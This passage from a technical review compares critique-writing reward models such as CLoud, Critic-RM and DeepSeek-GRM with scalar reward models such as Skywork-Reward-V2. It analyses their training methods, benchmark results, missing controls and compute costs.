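|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer trained on self-generated critiques | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Scoring layer trained on teacher's critiques | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

The 8B model trained on the better critiques scores about one point lower than a scalar model that writes no critiques, and both sizes choose worse answers than the scalar model in best-of-16 selection. So critiques can make a reward model worse even when they come from a strong critic.

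The likely reason is that the scoring layer trains on the teacher's critiques but is then used with the smaller model's. If the teacher's critiques nearly always flag a wrong value for the speed of light, for example, the scoring layer learns that an answer is probably fine when its critique mentions no error. The smaller model often misses such errors, so the scoring layer rates those wrong answers too highly. When the layer trains on self-generated critiques, it learns how reliable they are. The smaller loss at 70B fits this explanation, because a larger model's critiques should be closer to the teacher's. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same critic in training and at test.

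Some mismatch probably remains in the full method. In the second step, the model critiques the same answers it was just trained to critique using the teacher's examples, so its critiques of them may be better than its critiques of new answers. Splitting the data so that the model critiques only answers it has not trained on would remove this difference.

*MM-RLHF* (2025), which describes a reward model for answers about images and video, instead trains the scoring layer on ground-truth critiques, even though the model writes its own at test time. The paper's stated reason is that a model's critiques are noisy early in training. CLoud deals with that noise by teaching the model to write critiques before training the scoring layer.

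### The control missing from CLoud

Llama-3.1-405B supplied the preference labels, wrote the training critiques and judged the best-of-N comparison on ArenaHard. It chose the labels using ArenaHard's own judging prompt. Both reward models learned from its labels, but only CLoud also learned from its critiques. If the 405B model has unusual biases, CLoud was more likely to learn them, and that would have raised its ArenaHard score. The RewardBench gains are more reliable evidence because that benchmark's labels come from elsewhere.

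A more serious problem in both tests is that the two models had different training data. For each pair, the scalar model learned only which answer the teacher preferred, while CLoud also had two detailed critiques from a model with 405 billion parameters. Ankner and colleagues attribute CLoud's lead to writing a critique before scoring. It could also come from what the network learned while imitating the teacher, which might improve the scores even if the model wrote nothing at test time.

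Separating the two would require training another model on the same critiques with the same joint loss, but with its scoring layer reading the network's state at the end of the answer, before any critique. At test time, it would score in a single pass. If it kept most of the 4.65 and 5.84 points, critiques would be valuable as training text, and developers could skip generating them for every answer. Yang and colleagues use a related method that keeps the text layer and trains it on the answers themselves to regularise the model. Ankner and colleagues cite this method but don't compare CLoud with it. The RM-Distiller experiments suggest the extra model could do well, since learning to imitate the teacher's writing raised accuracy there without a critique at test time.

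An example from CLoud's appendix raises the same doubt. The question is "What is the smallest number which is one less than twice its reciprocal?" The correct answer is −2, and the rejected answer is −1. Substituting −1 shows the error, because one less than twice its reciprocal is −3. The 70B model nevertheless wrote in its critique that "The final answer, x = -1, is correct". It recommended adding a check of the solution but didn't do one. The 8B model also accepted −1 in its critique. Yet both models scored the correct answer higher, at 0.0193 against 0.0046 for the 70B model and 0.0027 against −0.0149 for the 8B model.

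The correct ranking must have come from something other than the critique's conclusion. The scoring layer also receives the answer itself, and its score may depend on the critique's tone or on small complaints in it, such as the 70B critique's objection to a stray "# Answer" at the end of the wrong answer. One example can't show how common this is, though the researchers say they drew it at random. The ablation shows that critiques do affect the scores in general, because otherwise changing the training critiques would probably not have lowered performance by 5.60 points. It doesn't show whether using the critiques for scoring produces the gain over a scalar model.

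Hugging Face's *Llama3 8B CLoud RM* lists public weights for both the scalar and the CLoud models, so other researchers can repeat the tests, but the missing control needs a new training run.

### Critic-RM: critiques without a teacher

Yu and colleagues trained the reward model on critiques written by its own starting checkpoint, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This checkpoint had already been trained to follow instructions, so it can write critiques without examples.

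They treat the critique as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved step between the answer and the preference. Let c and d be critiques of answers A and B. The probability that a labeller prefers A is then a sum over all possible critiques, with the prompt given throughout:

P(A beats B) = Σ P(A beats B | c, d) × P\*(c | A) × P\*(d | B)

The ideal critic, P\*, is unknown, and summing over every possible critique is infeasible, so the researchers use the model's own critic, Q, instead. By Jensen's inequality, the loss −log P(A beats B) is then at most the sum of a preference loss, averaged over critiques from Q, and a penalty for the distance between Q and P\*. Training can therefore teach the model to predict the preference from the critiques and to write critiques like those of the ideal critic.

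This does not define an ideal critique. Yu and colleagues assume that good critiques agree with the human labels, and approximate P\* in two stages.

The model first writes ten critiques of each answer, each ending in a score from 1 to 10. The researchers average the ten scores and keep a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average. Otherwise, they discard the pair and all twenty critiques. Critic-RM therefore needs preference labels but not a stronger model. Most of the labels come from public collections of human preferences. For mathematics, the researchers compared answers with the known solution, and for safety they added synthetic prompts.

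Next, the model refines the remaining critiques. In the summarising variant, it reads all ten critiques of an answer and writes new ones that keep the common points. In the ranking variant, it grades each critique from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep the best two. Neither variant uses the labels again, so a critique with a wrong argument can survive if the model judges it sound.

The final training does not follow the derivation exactly. It uses the kept critiques as P\*, which gives every other text a probability of zero. The distance to this P\* in the original direction is infinite for any critic that could write anything else. Yu and colleagues reverse the direction because they expect the original form to make the critic's output collapse. The reversed penalty amounts to next-token training on the kept critiques. The preference loss also uses these critiques rather than fresh samples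 from Q. The derivation motivates both losses, but what the model learns depends on the filter and the refinement.

Combining the losses is awkward because critique writing benefits from repeated training on varied text, while reward models tend to overfit after one pass over the data. The researchers therefore change the weights during training:

loss = λ × (critique loss) + (1 − λ) × (preference loss)

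In the first of two passes, λ is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. In the second pass, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, so the weight on the preference loss, 1 − λ, rises from 0 to 0.9.

CLoud's ablation suggests that Critic-RM may lose some accuracy because it trains on filtered critiques but then scores responses using unfiltered ones. The loss should be smaller than with critiques from a 405B teacher, since all of Critic-RM's critiques come from the same base model. Yu and colleagues don't test whether training the scoring layer on fresh, unfiltered critiques would work better.

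### Critic-RM on RewardBench

Yu and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on the same checkpoint and the same preference pairs, so their table is more useful than a comparison of published scores. The untrained model in the top row compares two answers shown together, while the other models score one answer at a time.

| Model built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
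|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted as a judge | 97.2% | 70.2% | 82.8% | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| Scalar model | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Method of Ye and colleagues | 97.6% | 76.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| CLoud | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

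Critic-RM beats the scalar model by 3.2 or 4.1 points, depending on the variant. The paper reports these gains as 3.7% to 4.7%, which are percentages of the scalar model's score.

CLoud's lead over the scalar model shrinks to 1.2 points, from 5.84 in the original paper. Yu and colleagues had an interest in CLoud doing worse than Critic-RM, but they had no obvious reason to make it do badly against a scalar model. Their checkpoint was already instruction-tuned, and their training data were different. With these, the scalar model alone scores about 3.6 points higher than the published 70B CLoud. As in the experiments with Command R, critiques add less when the starting checkpoint is better. (DeepSeek later retrained CLoud on Google's Gemma-2-27B as a baseline for its own reward model.)

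Much of Critic-RM's gain comes from safety, where accuracy rises by more than ten points, adding about 2.6 points to the four-category average. Reasoning, where extra computation ought to matter most, improves by only 0.9 or 2.6 points.

The critique prompts may explain part of the safety result. Yu and colleagues use different prompts for chat, mathematics, code and safety. The safety prompt includes the rule that the better answer refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones, which is close to what RewardBench's safety category measures. These prompts are for writing critiques, so the scalar model presumably did not receive them and had to learn the rule from the labels. A fairer baseline would add the same instructions to the scalar model's input.

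The filter is another possible source of the gain. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues mention that removing noisy preference pairs also improves the scalar model. They say the baselines used the same preference pairs as Critic-RM, but it isn't clear whether they mean before or after filtering. If the scalar model was trained on the unfiltered pairs, some of Critic-RM's lead comes from cleaner data.

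Averaging over 32 critiques raises the summarising variant to 90.5% and the ranking variant to 91.0%. CLoud gains 0.9 points from the same averaging, mostly in reasoning and safety. The improvement is larger than in CLoud's own paper, but averaging requires writing 32 critiques instead of one.

A small test supports the claim that critiques reduce bias. Yu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, most of the correct answers come from people and the wrong ones from GPT-4. The two groups mark the final answer differently, and the wrong answers all end with "# Answer", so a reward model could do well by recognising the format. CLoud's 70B model criticised the same marking in the reciprocal problem. When Yu's team rewrote the wrong answers to match the format of the correct ones, the scalar model's score fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost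 only 0.7 and 0.4 points. The paper's two tables of mathematics results swap the variants' scores, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The scalar model relied more on the format, although its loss was modest, and the test covers only one superficial feature in one subject.

### Fewer labels and unfamiliar data

To measure data efficiency, Yu and colleagues trained all the models on 10%, 30% and 50% of the pairs. The preprint has the exact averages on RewardBench:

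| Share of pairs | Scalar model | Method of Ye and colleagues | CLoud | Critic-RM, summarising | Critic-RM, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| 30% | 83.6% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 100% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.5% |

Both versions of Critic-RM, trained on 10% of the labels, beat the scalar model trained on all of them. The summarising variant's lead over the scalar model shrinks from 6.2 points at 10% of the data to 3.2 at 100%. Like the converging curves in Ye and colleagues' results, this fits the explanation that critiques make learning easier, and this time the scalar baseline is respectable.

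Two details weaken the claim of a tenfold saving. Without any reward training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scores 84.0% as a judge, more than the scalar model does after training on 30% of the pairs. The scalar model starts with an untrained scoring layer, so its first labels go toward recovering an ability the checkpoint already had. A model that outputs only a verdict would keep that ability without writing critiques, but the experiment doesn't include one.

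Safety again accounts for most of the difference. With 10% of the data, the scalar model scores 73.6% on safety, against 91.0% for the summarising variant. Averaged over the other three categories, both versions of Critic-RM score 86.6% with 10% of the pairs, slightly below the scalar model's 86.9% with all of them. With 30%, they exceed that score. Outside safety, Critic-RM therefore reduces the data needed to match the scalar model by a factor closer to three than ten, and even that figure is uncertain because the scalar model barely improves between 50% and 100% of the data.

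Yu and colleagues tested generalisation on three other datasets. CrossEval has 1,181 pairs on tasks such as coding, reasoning and tool use, and some tasks combine two abilities. QA Feedback contains answers to open-ended questions, and SHP contains Reddit posts ranked by votes or ratings.

| Model | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judge | 71.8% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
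| Scalar model | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CLoud | 72.0% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 73.0% | 60.4% | 67.9% |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 74.7% | 60.2% | 66.2% |

Both versions of Critic-RM beat the scalar model on all three, by about 2.6 points on average. Yu and colleagues find a larger advantage on tasks that combine two abilities. This is true for code with reasoning and for tools with code, but tools with reasoning shows no gain. CrossEval's seven subtasks average about 170 pairs each, so differences of a few points between subtasks mean little.

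The scalar model's average accuracy on these three collections is 21.9 points lower than its accuracy on RewardBench. The drop is 22.5 points for Critic-RM's summarising variant and 23.5 for its ranking variant. Critic-RM keeps most of its lead, but it loses slightly more accuracy than the scalar model, so by this measure it doesn't generalise better. The measure is rough because the collections differ in difficulty and label noise, and because RewardBench is not a sample of the training data either. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest judge in this comparison, gets only 60.7% on QA Feedback, which suggests that noisy labels limit every model there.

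Critic-RM was used to choose among sixteen answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MT-Bench, and it chose better answers than the scalar model. The chart for this result runs only from 8.00 to 8.75 on a ten-point scale, so the differences are fractions of a point. The researchers did not train a policy with Critic-RM.

Critic-RM's ablations show that the method is sensitive to training details. RewardBench accuracy falls if the weights of the two losses stay constant or if the model learns to score before it learns to write critiques. Two passes over the data work better than one, and a third adds little. Removing the filter also lowers accuracy, especially on Chat Hard, as does removing the refinement. None of the ablations trains the model on critiques and then has it score without writing one, a control that CLoud also lacks.

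### Are the critiques themselves any good?

A critique can improve a score without being correct, as in the reciprocal problem. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the critiques on CriticBench, which has 3,825 questions with answers from 17 language models. The test first measures how well critiques identify wrong answers, using an F1 score that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. Critic-RM scored 88.3 with summarising and 87.9 with ranking, compared with 80.8 for the untrained 70B model, 81.9 for CLoud and 87.0 for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

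The researchers then gave the critiques to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked it to correct the answers. With critiques from the untrained 70B model, 67.0% of its final answers were right. The figure was 69.6% with CLoud's critiques, 72.0% with the 405B model's, and 74.3% (summarising) or 73.9% (ranking) with Critic-RM's. The paper reports gains of 2.5% to 3.2% in reasoning accuracy, which match Critic-RM's relative improvement over the 405B model's critiques. The absolute improvement is 1.9 to 2.3 percentage points.

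This is the best evidence that Critic-RM learned something about critiques and not only about scores. A model trained on its own filtered output produced more useful criticism than a model almost six times its size. But the advantage is uneven. In mathematics, Critic-RM's critiques led to about 72% correct answers, compared with 63.4% for the 405B model's critiques. On common-sense questions they led to only 57%, less than the 59.3% for critiques from the untrained 70B model. The training pairs included many mathematics problems with known solutions, where agreement with the label is a reliable sign that a critique is right. There is no result for the 8B model correcting its answers without a critique, so the results rank the critics but don't show how much any critique helps.

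In one of the paper's examples, a useful critique contains a poor argument. The prompt is "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision." The preferred answer is about a delayed construction project, and the other is about fixing a software bug. The scalar model and CLoud both score the second answer higher. Critic-RM scores it 0.07, against 0.97 for the first. One objection in its critique is valid, that the second answer describes a problem rather than a decision. Another is that the second answer is hypothetical or fictional, but this is equally true of the first, which was also written by a language model.

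*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques of CLoud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of the reward rather than practical advice for revision. The paper presents a rival method, which trains a critic for code using the results of running the program. Its description fits CLoud better than Critic-RM, whose critiques did help a smaller model correct its answers. Neither method checks a critique's reasons against anything outside the model. CLoud learns to imitate its teacher, including its mistakes, and Critic-RM's filter uses only the scores that come with the critiques. More recent work, such as *EnGRICH* (2026), supervises the content of critiques with criteria drawn from human-written ones.

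## DeepSeek-GRM: critique and scalar models built on the same base, and the cost of sampling critiques

CLoud's lead over its scalar baseline shrank when Yu and colleagues retrained both models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, made a third comparison in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They trained CLoud, two scalar models and two generative judges on the same base model, Google's Gemma-2-27B. Averaged over four benchmarks, CLoud scored 68.7% and the Bradley-Terry scalar model 68.6%. DeepSeek-GRM, the group's own generative reward model, scored highest, at 69.9%.

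### How DeepSeek-GRM judges, and how it learns to

DeepSeek-GRM reads the prompt and all the answers together. It writes a few principles, meaning criteria suited to that prompt, then critiques the answers against them and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. For the two sunlight answers, the principles might be factual accuracy and whether the reason supports the conclusion. Liu and colleagues call this pointwise because every answer gets its own score. But unlike the Bradley-Terry model, DeepSeek-GRM can compare the answers while it writes.

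The principles came from a pilot experiment. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B got 59.1% of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs right without principles, 64.0% with principles it generated itself, and 68.0% with a filtered set from GPT-4o. The 68.0% is inflated because the filter kept principles that had led to the correct verdict on the same test pairs.

In the first of two training stages, rejection-based fine-tuning, the much larger DeepSeek-V2.5 judges each training item three times. The researchers discard judgments that give the top score to the wrong answer, and drop items DeepSeek-V2.5 gets right every time. They also collect some judgments after telling it which answer is best, although these sometimes skip the reasoning. Gemma then learns to imitate the 186,000 remaining judgments, mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples.

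The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 items. The model writes four judgments of each item. A judgment gets +1 if the labelled best answer has the highest score, with no tie, and −1 otherwise. The algorithm reinforces judgments whose reward is above their group's average, so an item provides no training signal about verdicts when all four are right or all four are wrong. Training is outcome-only, so a correct verdict gets the full reward even if the critique's argument is nonsense. This stage raised the average score from 68.8% to 69.9%.

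### Results by benchmark

Two of the columns below come from PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. PPE Preference contains people's votes between answers, and PPE Correctness contains answers that can be checked, for example in mathematics and code. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness. Every model judged without random sampling.

| Model built on Gemma-2-27B | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
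|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Pairwise scalar model | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| CLoud | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| Generative judge, pairwise verdict | 83.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

The RewardBench column probably contains a mistake. In the paper's detailed results, the Bradley-Terry model's four category scores average 87.1% and the pairwise scalar model's average 81.7%, the reverse of the published totals. If the totals were swapped, rather than the category scores, the Bradley-Terry model averages 70.0% over the four benchmarks and DeepSeek-GRM's lead disappears. The other three columns are not affected.

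The Bradley-Terry model is clearly better on both halves of PPE. Its biggest lead is in code, where it picks the correct program 68.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% for CLoud and 50.1% for DeepSeek-GRM, which is about what guessing would give. In mathematics, the scalar model leads DeepSeek-GRM by 73.2% to 68.8%. These results fit poorly with the argument that critiques help by adding computation. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct answers, whereas a generative model has to reason well enough to check the answer. When they gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct solution, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%, so it can compare an answer with a solution but often can't work out the solution itself.

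DeepSeek-GRM's lead over the scalar Bradley-Terry model on RMB comes entirely from harmlessness. It averages about 67% on the two harmlessness tests, compared with 42% for the Bradley-Terry model, which gets only 51.0% of the harmlessness pairs right. On helpfulness, the Bradley-Terry model is slightly ahead, 73.5% to 71.4%. Safety also accounted for most of Critic-RM's lead over its scalar baseline.

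Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-GRM has much less bias between domains than the scalar models and CLoud, where bias means uneven performance. One check is how far each model falls behind the best of the five on its worst benchmark. The gap is 11.1 points for the Bradley-Terry model, 10.8 for the pairwise scalar model, 6.9 for DeepSeek-GRM and 5.6 for CLoud. This supports their conclusion about the scalar models but not about CLoud.

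The comparison lacks a verdict-only model, so we can't tell whether the safety gain comes from the critiques or from keeping the text layer. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which judged the same pairs with written reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes hurt, in some cases because it brought in irrelevant factors. DeepSeek-GRM's strengths and weaknesses relative to the scalar model show nearly the opposite pattern. My best reading of the two experiments together is that the safety gain comes more from what a text-generating model has already learned about harmful requests than from the written critique.

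### Were the training data matched?

The models shared only part of their training data. The scoring layers of CLoud and the two scalar models were trained on the same preference data as DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement-learning stage, except for ratings of single answers. DeepSeek-GRM was also trained on the 186,000 teacher judgments and the 1.07 million instruction examples, neither of which was used to train the plain scalar models.

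These extras matter more than the gap between the designs. Removing the instruction examples from the first stage lowers the average from 68.8% to 63.3%. Without the teacher's judgments, the model reaches 68.7% after reinforcement learning, about the same as the Bradley-Terry model's published 68.6%. Without principles it reaches 67.5%, so critiques without principles do slightly worse than the scalar model. A fairer baseline would be a scalar model that starts from the checkpoint trained on the instruction examples. A better starting checkpoint helped Ye and colleagues' plain scalar model a lot.

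The single-answer ratings also affect the paper's result on ReaLMistake, a test of finding errors in single answers. DeepSeek-GRM scores 72.2 and the Bradley-Terry model 69.3 (50 is chance), but only DeepSeek-GRM was trained to rate answers one at a time.

CLoud may also have been at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues trained one Gemma model to write critiques and another to score them, while the original CLoud uses a single network for both. They also don't mention training the scoring model on self-generated critiques, and the original method was less accurate without that step.

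### Voting over many critiques

A scalar model gives an answer the same score every time, but DeepSeek-GRM can generate different principles and critiques each time it is run. Liu and colleagues sample several judgments and add up the scores. If three judgments give answer A scores of 8, 7 and 9 and answer B scores of 7, 7 and 6, A wins by 24 to 20, even though the second judgment was a tie. They shuffle the answers before each judgment so that a preference for one position tends to cancel out.

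A separate scalar model, the meta reward model, filters the judgments. It reads each one and estimates whether the verdict is correct, and only the better-rated half goes into the vote. The meta reward model's training data include judgments by DeepSeek-GRM itself, so it learns from the kind of text it filters.

| Judgments per item | CLoud | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-GRM with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
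| 1, most likely text | 68.7% | 69.9% | – |
| 1, random sample | 68.5% | 67.9% | – |
| 8, random samples | 68.8% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32, random samples | – | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that voting over eight judgments adds 2.7 points and voting over 32 adds 3.1, compared with a single random sample. But a developer who wants only one critique would have the model choose the most likely word at each step, which gives 69.9% accuracy. Compared with that, voting adds 0.7 points with eight judgments and 1.1 with 32, so most of the reported gain makes up for the accuracy lost by sampling at random. CLoud gains almost nothing from voting, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its scores hardly changing even when the critiques do.

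In the published totals, one critique with principles scores 1.3 points above the Bradley-Terry model, and voting over 32 adds another 1.1. The filter, which is itself a scalar model, adds 1.8, the largest gain of the three. When the filter keeps only the best-rated judgment out of 32, accuracy on PPE Correctness rises from 60.4% to 65.2%, while RMB falls from 69.7% to 65.2%. Both changes bring DeepSeek-GRM closer to the scalar models' pattern of scores, so the filter may be rating the answers as much as the critiques. Combining DeepSeek-GRM's votes with the Bradley-Terry model's scores would test this, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. With 32 judgments and the filter, DeepSeek-GRM still scores below the Bradley-Terry model on both halves of PPE, by 1.1 and 3.5 points.

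Liu and colleagues also argue that sampling can substitute for a larger model. With 32 votes, the 27B model scores 88.5% on RewardBench, against 88.4% for the 671B version. However, the larger version was trained without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 of the filtered judgments.

A judge can also use more computation by critiquing each step separately or by reasoning for longer. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares eight votes on a whole mathematical solution with one critique of each step, using similar computation. All four reasoning models tested located errors better when judging step by step, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Longer reasoning gives less consistent gains. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), about four times as much reasoning left Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the reference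 grades at 84.0% and raised the cost of 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement from 72% to 84%.

### What a critique costs

A language model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations for every token it reads or writes, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. This ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Take an input of 800 tokens and critiques of 300 tokens:

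| Method | Tokens processed | Operations | Relative to a scalar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 800 | 1,600N | 1 |
| One critique | 1,100 | 2,200N | 1.4 |
| Eight critiques, shared input | 3,200 | 6,400N | 4 |
| 32 critiques, shared input | 10,400 | 20,800N | 13 |

Sharing the input means the model processes it once and reuses the result for every critique. DeepSeek-GRM can't share it completely, because shuffling puts the two answers in either order, and each order is a different input. Eight critiques can therefore take up to 8,000N of compute. The filter is as large as DeepSeek-GRM and must also process the input and all eight critiques, which adds at least 6,400N.

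Writing a critique adds more delay than the operation count suggests. A scalar model processes all 800 tokens in parallel, while a 300-token critique has to be generated one token at a time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a measurement in which 1,000 samples took a scalar model 18.7 seconds and a generative one 92.5 seconds, about five times as long. Sampling eight critiques in parallel adds little further delay if there is enough hardware. Liu and colleagues still name efficiency as a limitation that holds back large-scale use in reinforcement learning.

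### Comparisons at equal compute

If a critique takes more compute than a score, a developer could use the extra compute for something else, such as generating more candidate answers. Research on this trade-off mostly concerns mathematics and code, and its results conflict.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports evidence in favour of critiques. Reasoning models that wrote out an evaluation chose among eight answers, while models that scored directly chose among 64, to keep total compute similar. The reasoning models' choices were 4.30 to 6.63% better, with an especially clear advantage in code. However, the two groups of evaluators were not built on the same base models.

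Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found the opposite for most budgets. They sampled solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and combined a scalar model's scores with a majority vote over the final answers. With 32 solutions, the vote alone was right 66.6% of the time, the scalar model alone 60.8%, and the combination 69.1%. Scoring added 2% to the computation needed to generate the solutions, while Heimdall, a model that writes out its checks, added more than 150% when it checked each solution once. The scalar combination did better up to a budget of 2.2 × 10^16 operations, roughly enough to generate 35 solutions. Above that, extra solutions improved its accuracy little, and Heimdall did better. The scalar model had 1.5 billion parameters and Heimdall 32 billion, so the experiment compares two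 practical options rather than two matched designs.

The majority vote may explain much of the conflict. Scalar models tend to give a few wrong answers very high scores, and the more answers there are to choose from, the more often one of these is picked. Montgomery and colleagues protect against this by adding the vote to their scalar model, while the direct scorers in the other paper chose among 64 answers without a vote. Voting also competes strongly with critiques. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), a critique-writing verifier needed eight times the compute to match a plain majority vote on mathematics problems, and 128 times to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. But open-ended conversations have no final answers to count, so voting isn't available for much of what reward models are used for.

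None of these experiments uses human preference pairs, but the published scores that Liu and colleagues list allow a rough comparison. By the arithmetic above, DeepSeek-GRM with 32 critiques takes as much compute as a scalar model with about 350 billion parameters. NVIDIA's scalar Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is close to that size and averages 70.5% on the four benchmarks, against 71.0% for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 critiques. The scalar ArmoRM-8B averages 69.2%, 0.7 points below DeepSeek-GRM with a single critique, using less than a quarter of the operations. Because the models' training data differ, these comparisons can't settle which design is better, but they show no sign of a large advantage for critiques at equal compute.

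## Scalar models with more data or written principles: Skywork-Reward-V2, RLBFF and a hybrid

The scalar baselines in the earlier comparisons learned from at most a few hundred thousand preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI trained eight scalar models on 26 million pairs, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and one of them is the 8-billion-parameter model that averages 84.1% on RewardBench 2.

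### Where the 26 million pairs came from

The researchers gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public collections. Language models had written prompts or answers in over 99% of them, and many of the labels were unreliable. Adding 12 million of these pairs without cleaning them barely improved a reward model.

The cleaning began with human labels. For each pair, a language model noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a good answer should contain, and how to choose between the two answers. Fewer than twenty annotators then judged pairs using these notes. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run, and they could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The paper reports fewer than 500,000 fully verified pairs, but at the stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months, the total would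 be closer to 100,000.

Language models then labelled more pairs, using these labels as a guide. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a scalar model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the unverified pool. Several language models, including reasoning models such as o4-mini, judged the new pairs, with human-labelled pairs as examples. This produced about a million pairs. Tens of millions remained, and the researchers kept a pair if its original label agreed both with a reward model trained only on human-verified data and with either the best reward model so far or the language-model judges.

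In an early version of the project, a reward model trained on the uncleaned data from all eight rounds averaged 72.2% over six benchmarks. Using language models to clean the data without human examples raised the average to 74.2%, and the human-guided method reached 79.0%. Adding the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed brought it to 83.0%.

So Skywork-Reward-V2 does use written judgments, but only before training. In one test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the written notes, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and chatbots as well. The scalar model learns from verdicts that people and language models reached by reasoning, searching and running code, and has to reproduce them in a single pass. The reasoning is therefore done once per training pair instead of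 once per answer scored.

### Results beside generative models

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 77.3% | 83.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with filter | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | – | – |
| J1-Llama-70B | 93.3% | 66.3% | 72.9% | – | 82.7% | 60.0% |
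| The language models that labelled the pairs, combined | 93.9% | 75.7% | 89.6% | 82.6% | 89.0% | 87.8% |

The 8B scalar model beats DeepSeek-GRM and J1 on every benchmark for which the table gives their scores. J1 is a judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving its verdict. On RewardBench 2, the scalar model is also two points ahead of the best version of LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter generative model that checks answers against written criteria and had topped that leaderboard shortly before.

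The bottom row is a more demanding comparison because the scalar model learned from these models' judgments. The scalar model beats them by 1.6 to 3.8 points on four of the six benchmarks in the table, but trails them by 6.2 points on PPE Correctness and 7.8 on JudgeBench, the two benchmarks where a judge has to work out which answer is correct. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, also beats the scalar model by 14 points on reasoning and 21 on coding when run at its highest setting, but loses by 9 on knowledge and 2 on mathematics.

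The training set contains so much public data that benchmark prompts could have leaked into it. The researchers removed every pair that shared a run of thirteen tokens with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter check afterwards found no contaminated pairs. On an internal test set, the 8B model agreed with human labels 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Leaked test questions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, although Skywork's own labelling rules may have shaped the internal test as well.

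### 20,000 pairs against 26 million

If critiques save labels, a critique-based model should be able to match Skywork's models with far fewer pairs. The closest comparison is *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B, also the base of one of Skywork's scalar models, on 20,000 pairs to judge in two ways. In fast mode, the model compares two answers and outputs "A" or "B" as its first token, which makes it a verdict-only model. In slow mode, it writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

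| Model | Output | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Score | 96.4% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | Score | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Fast mode, Qwen3-8B | Verdict | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
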